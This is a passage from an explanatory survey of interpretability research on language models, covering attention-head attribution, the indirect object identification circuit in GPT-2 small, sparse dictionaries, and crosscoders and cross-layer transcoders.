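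They used this method to trace the "Aunt Sally" prompt in both directions. The heads that copy "Sally" forward have high scores partly because they respond to names in general and partly because they respond to names of aunts and uncles. Information about "Aunt" reaches the "Sally" token in an earlier step, through heads that match first names with titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". Ge and colleagues had found that the corresponding step in GPT-2 small depends on position. Kamath and colleagues did not study position, which their model would need if the text mentioned several aunts.

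They tested the explanation by removing the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only from the chosen heads' attention computation. This stopped the induction, and the model predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads, possibly because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to intervene on less than half as many.

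On the multiple-choice prompt, the important heads attend to tokens with "correct answer" features. A constant query-side bias gives them this preference, and features for contexts that call for a multiple-choice answer strengthen it. The researchers changed the "correct answer" features on the options and report that the results support this mechanism. How the model identifies 1945 as correct remains unclear, because error nodes obscure the inputs from other tokens.

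In one example from Kamath and colleagues, the model answers "Yes" when asked whether bananas are yellow and "No" when asked whether they are red. Similar features on "banana" feed both answers, but through different attention heads. The researchers had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the stated one. What they call concordance heads attend to "banana" when the stated colour fits, and lead to features for plausible properties. Discordance heads attend to it when the colour doesn't fit, and lead to features for discordant statements.

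A graph that adds up all the heads would hide this mechanism, since the two answers differ in which heads carry the signal. To test the mechanism, the researchers replaced "yellow" with "red" only on the query side of these heads. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". The same heads also distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23, so they seem to check more than colours.

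These experiments are better evidence about attention than anything in the 2024 feature circuits, because they change one side of a pair and measure both the pattern and the output. They still explain attention scores rather than patterns. A head may attend to one token because the other tokens have low scores, so Kamath and colleagues have to look for such cases by hand.

### Replacing the attention layer

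Jermyn and colleagues had also tried to train a wide attention layer with many simple heads to imitate the original. They found some interpretable heads but could not get the training to work well. In the same month, He, Wang and colleagues published a version that did train, called Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025). Lorsa does for attention roughly what a transcoder does for an MLP. It takes the same input as the attention layer and learns to predict its output.

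In Pythia-160M, a Lorsa layer has about 6,000 heads in place of the original 12, and only the 64 most active contribute at each token. Each head reads one direction from the residual stream and writes one direction back. Its activity at token $i$ is a single number,

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

where $v_j$ is what the head reads at token $j$. The terms of the sum show which earlier tokens the activity came from. Groups of 64 heads share their query and key weights, and the layer has 18 million parameters against 2.25 million in the original. They trained a larger version for Llama-3.1-8B, with about 32,000 heads per layer.

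One Lorsa head in layer 5 of Pythia-160M performs induction only for the word "you". On the query side, it responds to words that often come before "you", such as "thank" or "with". On the key side, it responds to an earlier "you" that followed the same word. The "WebM" circuit uses the same mechanism. In the original model, two heads share this function almost equally. About a quarter of the Lorsa heads also correspond to several original heads.

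In Llama, some attention heads specialise in arithmetic. On "36+62=", three of them together identify the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions.

He, Wang and colleagues had a language model describe Lorsa heads and SAE features from examples that activate them, and scored the descriptions automatically. Lorsa did better than SAEs of the same size in 6 of 24 comparisons and worse in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. So the heads are about as easy to interpret as SAE features, and they also have an attention pattern to examine. But Lorsa's training objective covers only the layer's output, and its query and key weights differ from the model's. The difference might mean that Lorsa has separated behaviours that the original heads mix together, or that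 it produces the same output through a different attention computation from the model's.

Many of Lorsa's parameters also end up unused. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) attributes this partly to random starting weights, which are not matched to the small part of the available space that attention outputs occupy. When each group of Lorsa heads started in the part that one original head uses, far fewer parameters went unused and the reconstruction improved.

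Each head copies along a single direction, but He, Wang and colleagues could not simplify the selection of tokens to attend to in the same way. Performance fell as they reduced the number of query and key dimensions, so they kept as many as the original heads have. Jermyn and colleagues had similar trouble with one-dimensional pairs, which suggests that attention to a token often depends on several directions at once.

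Several later methods allow for this. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) looks for the low-dimensional signals that earlier components write and that cause a head to attend to a token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space that queries and keys share into small, interpretable subspaces, and explains a high attention score by the alignment of a query and a key within one of them. The ICML version reports subspaces for semantic categories and for binding (tracking which items in a text belong together).

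## Tests against known circuits, chiefly indirect object identification

A trace through dictionary features can look plausible and still be wrong. One check is to run the method on a behaviour that researchers have already explained by other means. For GPT-2 small, that behaviour is usually indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, and several groups compared their dictionaries with that circuit in 2024.

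### The circuit in terms of heads

A person could do the task by finding the names in the sentence, discarding the one that appears twice and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that the heads do much the same:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend back to the first "John" and record that the name is a repeat and where it stood before. Induction heads supply the same information by another route. Previous token heads have already marked the word after the first "John" as following "John", and the induction heads attend to that word.
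2. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, here "John") attend to the second "John" and pick up this information. They pass it to the queries of the name mover heads.
3. The name movers, also at "to", copy whichever name they attend to. The S-inhibition heads steer them away from "John", so they attend to "Mary" and raise its logit.

Of the other two classes, negative name movers lower the logits of the names they attend to, perhaps to reduce the model's loss when it is wrong. Backup name movers take over when researchers disable the regular ones. Disabling all the regular name movers reduced the preference for "Mary" by only 5%.

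The researchers found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a refinement of activation patching. They ran the model on an IOI prompt but replaced one head's output with its output on a prompt with three unrelated names. They let the new output reach only a chosen target, such as the logits or the name movers' queries, without passing through other heads. This separates a head's direct effect from its effect through later heads.

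They then tested what each class of head does. To check that name movers copy names, for example, they multiplied the vector at a name by a head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding. For name movers, the name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The S-inhibition heads carry two signals, a token signal that amounts to "avoid the name John" and a position signal that amounts to "avoid the place where John first appeared". The position signal had the larger effect. Wang and colleagues traced it to the duplicate token and induction heads, because altering only the position information in those heads' output reduced performance at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. They did not work out how the signal represents a position.

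### Why the known circuit is an imperfect test

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit of sparse features in GPT-2 small, uses IOI because the answer is a single token, the names and sentence templates are easy to vary, and there is an existing account of the mechanism to compare with. A dictionary method that found no trace of name movers on these prompts would probably be flawed.

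But the circuit explains only part of the task. Wang and colleagues measured the difference in logit between the two names. GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on 99.3% of their prompts, but the right name's average probability is only 49%. On a later set of prompts, the right name scored higher than the wrong one about 99% of the time but was the model's top prediction only about 91% of the time, because another word sometimes scored higher than both. A feature that makes names in general more likely may matter for the answer without affecting the difference between the two names.

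The circuit is also incomplete. When Wang and colleagues replaced all other heads with their average outputs on prompts with unrelated names, the circuit kept 87% of the original logit difference of 3.56. But a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model, so different circuits can score well on this test. They therefore disabled the same heads in the circuit and in the full model, which should do similar damage if the circuit contains everything relevant. The damage was similar for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads, but a deliberate search found sets that left the logit differences of the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart, almost as much as the original logit difference.

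The account also leaves out MLPs. Disabling any single MLP after the first did little harm, but disabling all of them together destroyed the behaviour. Path patching doesn't reveal their role because it counts a route through an MLP as a direct connection. A dictionary method that finds an extra component may therefore be right, and one that finds only the known heads may have the same omissions as the account.

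Because the circuit is well known, an AI agent that appears to discover it may only be remembering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's main classes of heads and their roles, though it credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research and UC Berkeley. People who label features after reading about name movers can also find what they expect. The blind case studies on transcoders hid the text to guard against this.

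### The same heads with different features

Ge and colleagues applied hierarchical attribution, their method of pruning a graph during the backward pass, to two versions of the prompt. One begins "When Mary and John went to the store" and the other "When John and Mary went to the store". Both continue "John gave the bag to", and GPT-2 small correctly predicts "Mary" each time.

The result largely matches the known circuit at the level of heads. Features that copy the name come from heads 6 and 9 of layer 9, two of the three original name movers. Other features correspond to the S-inhibition, induction and previous token heads. The lists differ in some places, such as S-inhibition, where Ge and colleagues name heads 3 and 6 of layer 7 and head 10 of layer 8, while the original four are heads 3 and 9 of layer 7 and heads 6 and 10 of layer 8.

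Their list also has no counterpart to the negative name movers. The pruning rule drops every node that lowers the target, so this gap would appear whatever the model does. The pruned graph alone would give no reason to suspect that negative name movers exist.

The features add something the heads could not show, which is that the model handles the two word orders differently. In the John-first prompt, the trace runs as follows:

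1. "Mary" comes straight after "and", which activates a feature for the second member of a pair, called a "consecutive entity".
2. At the second "John", an induction feature indicates that "and" followed "John" last time. It even raises the logit of "and", although "and" is not the next word here.
3. At "to", an association feature uses this information to look for the name after "and".
4. The name mover attends to the consecutive entity and copies "Mary".

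This can't work in the Mary-first prompt, where "Mary" comes before "and". GPT-2 reads from left to right, so its processing of "Mary" can't depend on the "and John" that follows. Instead, "Mary" activates a "center entity" feature, which responds to people or things likely to be the main topic. Features on the words after the pair record that two names joined by "and" have just appeared, and induction features carry this information to the second "John". The last token then attends to the center entity.

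The appendix by Ge and colleagues lists several features with the same role in both circuits, such as those for the individual names and for "the previous token was John", so their claim that the circuits consist of completely different features goes too far. The circuits differ in how the model marks "Mary" and how it later finds that mark. The evidence comes from only one pair of prompts, and Ge and colleagues call their interpretation non-rigorous. They did not, for example, remove the consecutive-entity feature to see whether the model then fails on only one of the two word orders.

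### What the position signal contains

Kissane and colleagues used SAEs on attention outputs to study the unexplained position signal and, unlike Ge and colleagues, tested their explanation by intervening. They began with the layer-5 attention output, since that layer contains induction heads. They set one feature at a time to zero and measured the change in the logit difference between the names. Zeroing any one of three features caused a notable drop. All three were active on repeated words that had earlier appeared right before or after "and".

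This suggested that the signal might record only whether the repeated name came before or after "and", not a position such as "second word" or "eight words ago". Knowing the side is enough to choose between two names, because if "John" was on one side, the answer is on the other.

The explanation would also account for the unexpected role of induction heads, which find what followed a word the last time it appeared. The word after "John" was "and" in the John-first prompt and "went" in the Mary-first prompt, so it shows which side of "and" the name was on. The heads therefore need no separate mechanism for positions.

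To test the hypothesis without relying on the SAEs, Kissane and colleagues ran two patching experiments. In each, they replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from a different prompt:

| Changes in the other prompt | Side of "and" preserved? | Logit difference recovered |
|---|---|---|
| New names, extra text at the start, extra text between the two mentions of the repeated name | Yes | 93% |
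| "and" becomes "alongside" | No "and" present | 43% |

The percentages run from 0% when these outputs are zero to 100% in the unpatched model. If the logit difference were 1.5 at 0% and 3.5 at 100% (invented figures), the two results would be 3.36 and 2.36.

The first experiment changes the names, their absolute positions and the distance between the repeats, yet nearly all the effect remains. The second keeps all of those the same, but only 43% of the effect remains without "and". This is strong evidence that "and" matters more than position in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't show that "and" is the entire signal. Some of the mechanism may respond to "alongside" as it does to "and", since both join two names. The outputs may also carry other information, such as the fact that the name is a repeat.

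This is a better use of a known circuit than checking whether a dictionary finds the same heads. The original work had left a question open, the features suggested an answer, and a test that didn't depend on the dictionary supported it. Ge and colleagues had independently found features related to "and", with dictionaries they trained themselves. But both groups studied sentences in which "and" joins the names, so their results don't show how GPT-2 keeps track of two people introduced in separate sentences.

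### Recovering the circuit from discrete codes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024), O'Neill and Bui used the known circuit to score how well an automatic method picks out the relevant heads. The method trains SAEs on attention head outputs and converts the features into discrete codes. It then looks for heads that produce codes on examples of the task that they don't produce on contrasting examples. If a head produces codes 3 and 17 on IOI prompts but codes 3 and 8 on contrasting prompts, code 17 is evidence that the head is part of the circuit. To find edges, the method looks at which codes occur together in different heads.

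O'Neill and Bui compare the results with those of ACDC, the edge-by-edge patching method, and report that discrete features find both heads and edges well. The approach needs no patching, but a distinctive code shows only that a head responds to the task, not that its output affects the answer. Like attribution patching, the method would overlook a head that does the same thing on both sets of prompts, such as one that always copies the previous token.

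These tests measure success by agreement with a circuit found by hand, as did the earlier comparison of ACDC with attribution patching. A method would therefore score lower for finding a head that the original search missed, and the search may have missed some, since the circuit failed the completeness test.

### Supervised dictionaries as a standard

Identifying the right heads is only a small part of what researchers want from a dictionary. They also want its features to capture the information in those heads and to let them change that information. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) uses the IOI circuit to build a dictionary that does both, then measures how far SAEs fall short of it.

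They described each prompt by three attributes: the answer (IO), the repeated name (S), and which of the two comes first (Pos). They then approximated each activation $\mathbf{a}$ in the circuit's heads as the overall average plus one vector per attribute:

$$\mathbf{a} \approx \bar{\mathbf{a}} + \mathbf{u}_{\text{IO}} + \mathbf{u}_{\text{S}} + \mathbf{u}_{\text{Pos}}$$

The vector for "the answer is Mary" is the average activation over all prompts with that answer, minus the overall average $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$. Suppose activations have two dimensions, the overall average is (1, 1), and the average for "Mary" is (3, 1). Her vector is then (2, 0). If the average for "Anna" is (1, 3), her vector is (0, 2). To change the answer from Mary to Anna in an activation of (3.6, 2.1), we subtract Mary's vector and add Anna's, which gives (1.6, 4.1).

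Makelov and colleagues used 20,000 prompts to compute these vectors for the queries, keys, values and outputs of all 26 heads. They compared the vectors with two sets of SAEs, one trained on IOI prompts and the other on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The comparison had three parts.

**Approximation.** They replaced activations with their reconstructions and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name remained. They also removed the reconstruction and kept only the error, to see whether the error contained anything useful. The supervised dictionaries did well on both tests. The SAEs trained on IOI prompts were significantly worse but still usable, and those trained on web text were notably worse than that.

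The control test checked whether editing an activation to change one attribute of the prompt led to the same prediction as inserting the real activation from a prompt with that change. With the supervised dictionary, swapping a single vector gave the same prediction more than 80% of the time. For the SAEs, an algorithm chose the best features to remove and add for each prompt, regardless of what the features meant. With SAEs trained on IOI prompts, editing up to six features could change the word order and, to a small extent, the answer. SAEs trained on web text often needed edits to 32 or more features, and these edits sometimes removed nearly everything the SAE had contributed to the activation. The results for the repeated name were harder to interpret because the model's prediction often stayed the same even when the real activation was inserted.

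**Interpretability.** They looked for features that were active on most prompts in a recognisable set, such as those where the answer is a particular name and comes first, and on few other prompts. Both sets of SAEs had many such features, and each head's features matched its role in the original circuit.

The SAEs trained on web text thus passed the test of agreement with the known circuit but did badly on control. As a baseline, Makelov and colleagues trained another set of SAEs on IOI prompts, freezing the feature directions at their random starting values and training only the other parameters. The SAEs trained on web text did about as well at editing attributes as these SAEs with random directions. Features with sensible labels can evidently still be poor tools for editing the information they seem to represent.

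This is compatible with the clear effect of the three features that Kissane and colleagues found, because deleting one feature to see whether performance drops is easier than replacing one name with another, which requires removing every trace of the first and supplying the second. Makelov and colleagues also trained SAEs for individual parts of each head and say they did not tune them exhaustively, so better training might narrow the gap.

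Their experiments revealed two ways in which SAEs can divide information badly even when trained on the task itself. One of them, occlusion, appeared in the queries of name mover head 0 in layer 10. These queries contain both the answer and the repeated name, and removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. The SAEs learned many features for the answers but few for the repeated names, whose vectors are slightly shorter. When the researchers shrank the vectors for the answers, the SAEs found more of the repeated names. A graph built from the original SAEs would have put much of the information about the repeated name in the error node, or lost it.

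The other problem is over-splitting. Word order has only two values, but the SAEs often represented it with ten or more features, each active on a small and seemingly arbitrary subset of prompts. SAEs trained with different random seeds and training sets learned features that were more alike than chance would predict, so overfitting does not fully explain the splitting. In a toy model with two clusters of points, Makelov and colleagues showed that a large SAE with suitable random features can reach a lower training loss than one with a single feature per cluster. Training can therefore favour the fragmented description over the one a person would want.

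The supervised dictionary has the opposite weakness, since it can represent only what its designers thought to label. All of their templates join the two names with "and", so "the answer comes first" and "the answer comes before 'and'" are true of the same prompts. The dictionary would work equally well whichever property GPT-2 represents, so it could not have led to Kissane and colleagues' discovery. It did reveal that the same name mover's queries contain the answer, which reduces the head's attention to it. The original account of the circuit doesn't mention this effect.

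### Circuit tracing on the greater-than task

Indirect object identification would be a poor first test of the 2025 method. In the decisive step, S-inhibition heads change where the name-mover heads attend, and a graph with frozen attention patterns leaves that step out. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, therefore uses the greater-than task, which GPT-2 small performs largely in its MLPs.

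They trained a cross-layer transcoder with 49,152 features in each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, of which an average of 79 were active. They built an attribution graph for one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". For each of the ten most likely next tokens, they took the 16 features with the strongest edges to it. Finally, they ran about 100 versions of the prompt with different starting years and recorded which final years each feature directly promoted.

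Michael Hanna and others had made the same kind of chart for individual MLP neurons, and found neurons that promote years above the starting year and suppress those below it. The transcoder features that Goodfire picked out were more varied:

| Feature | Starting years with an effect | Final years promoted |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | Nearly all, with little difference between them | Above 12, and especially above 60 |
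| 461858 | 06 to 14 | 10 to about 30 |
| 349410 | 11 only | Around 11 |
| 402486 | Below 27 | Low years, which is often wrong |
| 399423 | Odd years | Even years |

The graph led to features relevant to the task without the series of interventions that the original study needed. Several of these features respond just before a larger number in ordinary text, including a date in Roman numerals. The feature that promotes even years was new. It is also active on "and" in "pros and cons", so the researchers suggest that it represents opposites in general.

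The replication did not recover a set of features that each compare two years. Feature 425104 is the strongest input to the answer "18", but it promotes 62 even when the war began in 1790. Feature 349410 looks more like an entry in a lookup table. Many such features could still produce a comparison together if each starting year activated a different combination. The charts can't show whether this happens because each shows only one feature's direct effect on the output.

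Some of the mismatch probably arises because the original study chose neurons by their effects over many prompts, whereas Goodfire chose features from the graph for 1711, which would favour features specific to years near 11. The researchers suggest that combining several prompts might remove distracting features and give a cleaner circuit. They report no experiment that switches off a feature in GPT-2 itself, so it remains unclear whether the model uses opposites and lookup entries for this task, or whether the transcoder uses them to reproduce the output of neurons that compare the years more directly.

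## Crosscoders and features that persist across layers

The cross-layer transcoder in Goodfire's replication has features that write to many layers at once, whereas most earlier dictionaries covered one layer each. Because the residual stream carries information forward, dictionaries at layers 5 and 6 will often both learn a feature for the same concept. The link between two such features may show only that the concept is still present, as in the parenthesis tree that Cunningham and colleagues built.

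### One concept, ten features

Suppose the MLP in layer 3 detects that a text is in French, and the MLP in layer 13 uses this to predict a French word. If each layer has an SAE on its residual stream input, this one concept appears as ten features, one for each of layers 4 to 13, with nine links between them.

The chain also makes the concept harder to trace. If each dictionary captures 95% of the concept and leaves 5% in the error, then 95% of each feature's activity comes from the previous feature and 5% from an error node. Over nine steps, only 0.95⁹, or 63%, of the last feature's activity traces back to the first through features alone. The graph attributes the other 37% to paths through error nodes, even though the model only kept the same vector from layer to layer.

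The graph grows even larger when concepts combine. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which two features persist over five layers and MLPs compute a third from them partway through. Per-layer SAEs would represent these three concepts with 13 features, and most of the links between those features would only show that a concept persists from one layer to the next.

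Transcoders avoid this kind of duplication because a layer-3 feature can connect directly to a layer-13 feature through the residual stream. But they still produce near-duplicates when several MLPs write the same concept. He et al. had seen a similar pattern in Othello-GPT, where most contributors to one feature had the same or similar meanings.

### How long features last

Estimates of persistence depend on what counts as the same feature. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) compared every pair of features in adjacent layers by when they were active. They ran GPT-2 small on 10 million tokens, using a public SAE with 24,576 features for each layer's residual stream.

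One of their measures is the Pearson correlation between the two features' activities. Three others count the tokens on which a feature reaches at least 20% of its maximum activity. Suppose an earlier feature does so on 100 tokens, a later one on 80, and both on 60:

- Jaccard similarity is the share of tokens with either feature that have both, here 60/120 = 0.5.
- Sufficiency is the share of the earlier feature's tokens on which the later one is also active, here 60/100 = 0.6.
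- Necessity is the share of the later feature's tokens on which the earlier one is also active, here 60/80 = 0.75.

Balcells and colleagues counted a feature as passed through if it correlated at 0.95 or higher with some feature in the next layer. By this standard, more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and the share rose to 80% in later layers. A feature for panic persisted from layer 0 to layer 5, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 between its versions in adjacent layers. GPT-3.5 had labelled one version as instances of the word "panic" and another as words about urgency or crisis, so the labels alone would have suggested that the concept had changed.

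The cut-off is strict, and a feature can fail it because two separately trained dictionaries divide the same information differently. The researchers also looked for lost features in the next layer's reconstruction error and found no sign of them, but they searched only along each feature's old direction. They would have missed a concept that had moved to a new direction.

Some new features looked like combinations of old ones. A layer-2 feature for Estonia was almost never active unless two layer-1 features were also active, one for the Baltic region and one for certain place names, especially Estonian ones. This resembles an "and", but it shows only that the features occur together, not that the two layer-1 features are enough to produce the layer-2 feature. When the researchers ablated features, correlation was only weakly related to causal effect.

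Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, compared the features' weights instead, which requires no text. They matched each of the roughly 16,000 features at one layer of Gemma 2 2B with a different feature at another layer, choosing the pairing that minimised the squared differences between the paired weights. They first rescaled the weights because residual-stream vectors grow with depth. Each feature in these SAEs has a threshold $\theta$ below which it stays off. Dividing its encoder weights by $\theta$ and multiplying its decoder weights by $\theta$ leaves the reconstruction unchanged but makes the decoder weights reflect the typical size of activations at that layer.

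A language model judged whether the published descriptions of matched features meant the same thing. When matching started from layers 10, 12 and 20, similarity declined gradually but remained significant for about five layers. In the earliest layers, almost no matched pairs had the same meaning. Balagansky and colleagues attribute this mainly to the choice of SAEs, since the average number of active features drops from 141 in layer 2 to 59 in layer 3, then rises to 125 in layer 4. SAEs with more similar averages gave better results.

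They also tried to skip a layer by encoding its input, swapping each active feature for its match, and decoding with the next layer's dictionary. From layer 10 onwards, this did little harm. But passing on the earlier layer's reconstruction unchanged worked as well or better, so the test is stronger evidence that the stream changes little in one layer than that the matches are correct. A one-to-one matching must also give every feature a partner, even one that has split in two or disappeared.

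Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained a single SAE on the residual-stream vectors from every layer, mainly in Pythia models. Each feature has one direction and can be active at any layer. Over 10 million tokens, most features were active at several layers, but on a single token a feature was usually active at only one. For example, a feature might be active only at layer 4 on one token and only at layer 9 on another. For one token, the variance of a feature's activity over layers was about 1% to 10% of its variance over all tokens. Lawson and colleagues had expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on.

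This seems to conflict with the idea that a concept can persist for ten layers. The model may keep the concept but change its direction, so that a dictionary with one direction per feature no longer captures it. It may also be that stronger concepts displace a persistent but weak one, because each vector could use only 32 features.

### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder allows for changes of direction by giving each feature a single activity but separate vectors at every layer. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the design in a preliminary research note from Anthropic, which also uses it to compare two models. If $a^{\ell}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ for one token, the activity of feature $i$ and the reconstruction of each layer are

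$$f_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell} e_i^{\ell} \cdot a^{\ell} + b_i\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^{\ell} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\ell} + b^{\ell}$$

The encoder adds up evidence from all layers before the ReLU. The decoder vector $d_i^{\ell}$ gives the feature's direction and strength at layer $\ell$.

Suppose the French feature receives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 from three layers and has a bias of −0.2, so its activity is 1. If its decoder vectors are (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), the feature has the same strength at all three layers, but its direction turns by 90 degrees between the first and the third. A dictionary with only the direction (1, 0) would detect the concept at strengths of 1, 0.8 and 0, missing it at the third layer. A crosscoder counts a feature as the same at two layers if it's active on the same tokens, whatever its direction.

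Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} \lVert a^{\ell} - \hat{a}^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_{\ell} \lVert d_i^{\ell} \rVert$$

The penalty multiplies each feature's activity by the sum of its decoder norms. Without the norms, training could evade the penalty by shrinking the activity and enlarging the decoder vectors. One could also treat all of a feature's decoder vectors as one long vector and use its norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared norms. The two choices reward different features, as these invented cases with an activity of 1 show:

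| Decoder norms at four layers | Sum of norms | Norm of the long vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0.1, 0, 0 | 1.1 | 1.005 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 2 |

When the sparsity penalty sums a feature's decoder norms across layers, a feature that spans four layers has the same penalty as four single-layer features of the same strength. The loss is therefore comparable to the total loss of separate SAEs, and the penalty does not favor merging features. The limited size of the dictionary does, because replacing four single-layer features with one shared feature frees three places for other concepts.

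With the norm of the long vector, spreading a feature over four layers halves the penalty, and a slight presence at a second layer adds almost nothing to it. This encourages shared features and makes layer-specific ones harder to find. Lindsey and colleagues used the sum in all their experiments. They suggest the long vector's norm for researchers who need neither layer-specific features nor a comparison with SAEs, because it gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the total number of active features.

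### Global and causal versions

The formula above describes a global, or acausal, crosscoder, in which every feature reads from all layers. It can show which layers share a concept, but it is awkward for tracing causes because a feature's effect at layer 2 may depend on activations from layer 15, which can't influence layer 2 in the model.

Lawson and colleagues had tried and abandoned a similar design that joined all the layers' activations into one long vector. Each feature had only one activation value per token, so they could not plot how its activity changed across layers. They also doubted that one set of features should describe a token at every depth, because early layers mostly represent the word itself and later layers represent more of its context.

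In a weakly causal crosscoder, each feature reads from one layer and helps reconstruct that layer and all later ones. Lindsey and colleagues give the example of one feature that reads at layer 1 and another that reads at layer 10. If the second feature responds to what the first contributes at layer 10, a single edge in the graph can connect the two. With per-layer SAEs, the researcher would have to follow the same concept through a chain of copies in different layers.

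A strictly causal crosscoder predicts only outputs that come after the point where the feature reads. The cross-layer transcoder is of this kind.

### Comparison with per-layer SAEs

Lindsey and colleagues trained global crosscoders on the residual stream of an 18-layer model and compared them with sets of 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of features, the crosscoders had a much lower loss. This suggests that the layers share much of their structure, but the comparison favors crosscoders, since each crosscoder feature has 18 encoder and 18 decoder vectors. Training a crosscoder with $F$ features takes as much compute as training 18 SAEs with $F$ features each. At large budgets, crosscoders needed about twice the compute of SAEs to reach the same loss.

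The crosscoder's largest gain over separate SAEs was that it needed fewer active features to describe all 18 layers at once. A "French" feature that is active throughout the model is counted 18 times with separate SAEs but only once with a crosscoder. Someone could in principle merge the SAE features afterwards by grouping those with similar activity, but randomness in SAE training makes the groups hard to identify.

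Neither of two designs meant to reduce compute offered a clearly better trade-off. Restricting each feature to a window of neighbouring layers changed the loss roughly in proportion to the window's width, so no width stood out. Weakly causal crosscoders needed three to four times as many features as global ones to reach the same loss. They were slightly more efficient than global crosscoders in training compute and slightly less efficient than SAEs, though faster code for sparse features might make them more efficient than SAEs.

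### How widely features spread

Lindsey and colleagues plotted the decoder norms of 50 random features to see in which layers each was present. Most features peaked at one layer and weakened on either side. Some faded abruptly, but many faded gradually and had substantial norms across most or all of the model. Their decoder directions were much more stable across layers than chance would predict, but still drifted considerably, even where the norms stayed high. This supports the explanation that a single direction shared across layers can fail to capture a concept that persists through them.

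A smaller crosscoder suggested that some of the drift comes from the MLPs. It reads the residual stream before an MLP and reconstructs both that input and the MLP's output. Its features fell into three distinct groups: those present only in the input, only in the output, or in both. Features in both had only loosely similar input and output directions, so the MLP seems to preserve many concepts but represent them in a new direction. Features only in the output were often more abstract than the input features that drive them. One responds to words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and its strongest inputs each respond to one such word in particular contexts.

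Decoder norms may overstate how much a crosscoder uses each layer. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on eight points in the middle layers of four models. For each feature, they divided the sum of its decoder norms by the largest one, which gives 8 for a perfectly even spread and 1 for a feature at a single layer. The average on Pythia-410M was above 7. They then blanked one layer's input at a time and calculated the same ratio from the relative changes in the feature's activity, which gave an average of only about 2. For example, if blanking one layer changes the activity by 80% and blanking each of the other seven changes it by 10%, the ratio is 1.5/0.8, or 1.9.

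Demou and colleagues conclude that standard crosscoders largely fail to find cross-layer features. But the blanking test measures only which layers a feature reads from, and its concept may also be present in others. If every layer contains "French", reading one layer is enough to detect it, and weakly causal crosscoders read from one layer by design. These crosscoders also had no penalty on decoder norms, since the researchers fixed the average number of active features instead, so large norms at every layer are less surprising than they would be with the loss that Lindsey and colleagues used.

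Their other results are harder to dismiss. On Gemma 2 2B, the standard crosscoder had twice the squared error of per-layer SAEs, and its features scored 51.2 when used to classify text, compared with 64.8 for the SAEs' features. Its features also did worse at classification on both Pythia models, though slightly better on GPT-2 small. This may be partly because the crosscoder had to describe eight layers with an average of 64 active features.

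To improve on this, Demou and colleagues tied each feature's weights across layers and blanked random layers during training. Together, these changes doubled the blanking ratio on Pythia-410M. Features with high ratios often had clear meanings, such as US states and cities, while those with low ratios responded to digits or punctuation. Tying the weights alone did not raise the ratio, but it gave the best classification scores on all four models, including 81.9 on Gemma, compared with 73.0 for both changes together. Reading from more layers therefore can't explain the improvement in classification.

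### From crosscoders to cross-layer transcoders

Lindsey and colleagues also hoped to collapse computation that a model spreads over several layers. The MLP in layer 6 receives the same residual stream as the MLP in layer 5, plus the outputs of the layer 5 MLP and the layer 6 attention block. If these additions don't matter for a particular computation, the two MLPs can work on it in parallel, as if they were one wider layer. An 18-layer model has room to do this at every step of a four-step computation. The researchers call this cross-layer superposition because it spreads a feature over neurons in several layers.

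Suppose layer 5 writes 60% of the French feature and layer 6 writes the other 40%, both from the same evidence. Separate transcoders would learn one feature for each layer. If each feature has ten incoming and ten outgoing edges, the graph has 40 edges for one step of computation, while a merged feature would have 20.

Many features' decoder norms rise gradually across layers, which is consistent with this picture. But Lindsey and colleagues point out that one layer could also produce a feature that the next layer amplifies, in which case the two layers perform successive steps. Norms alone can't distinguish these two cases.

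A crosscoder on the residual stream would merge the parallel parts, but it would also have to reconstruct everything the stream merely carries. The cross-layer transcoder predicts only what the MLPs add:

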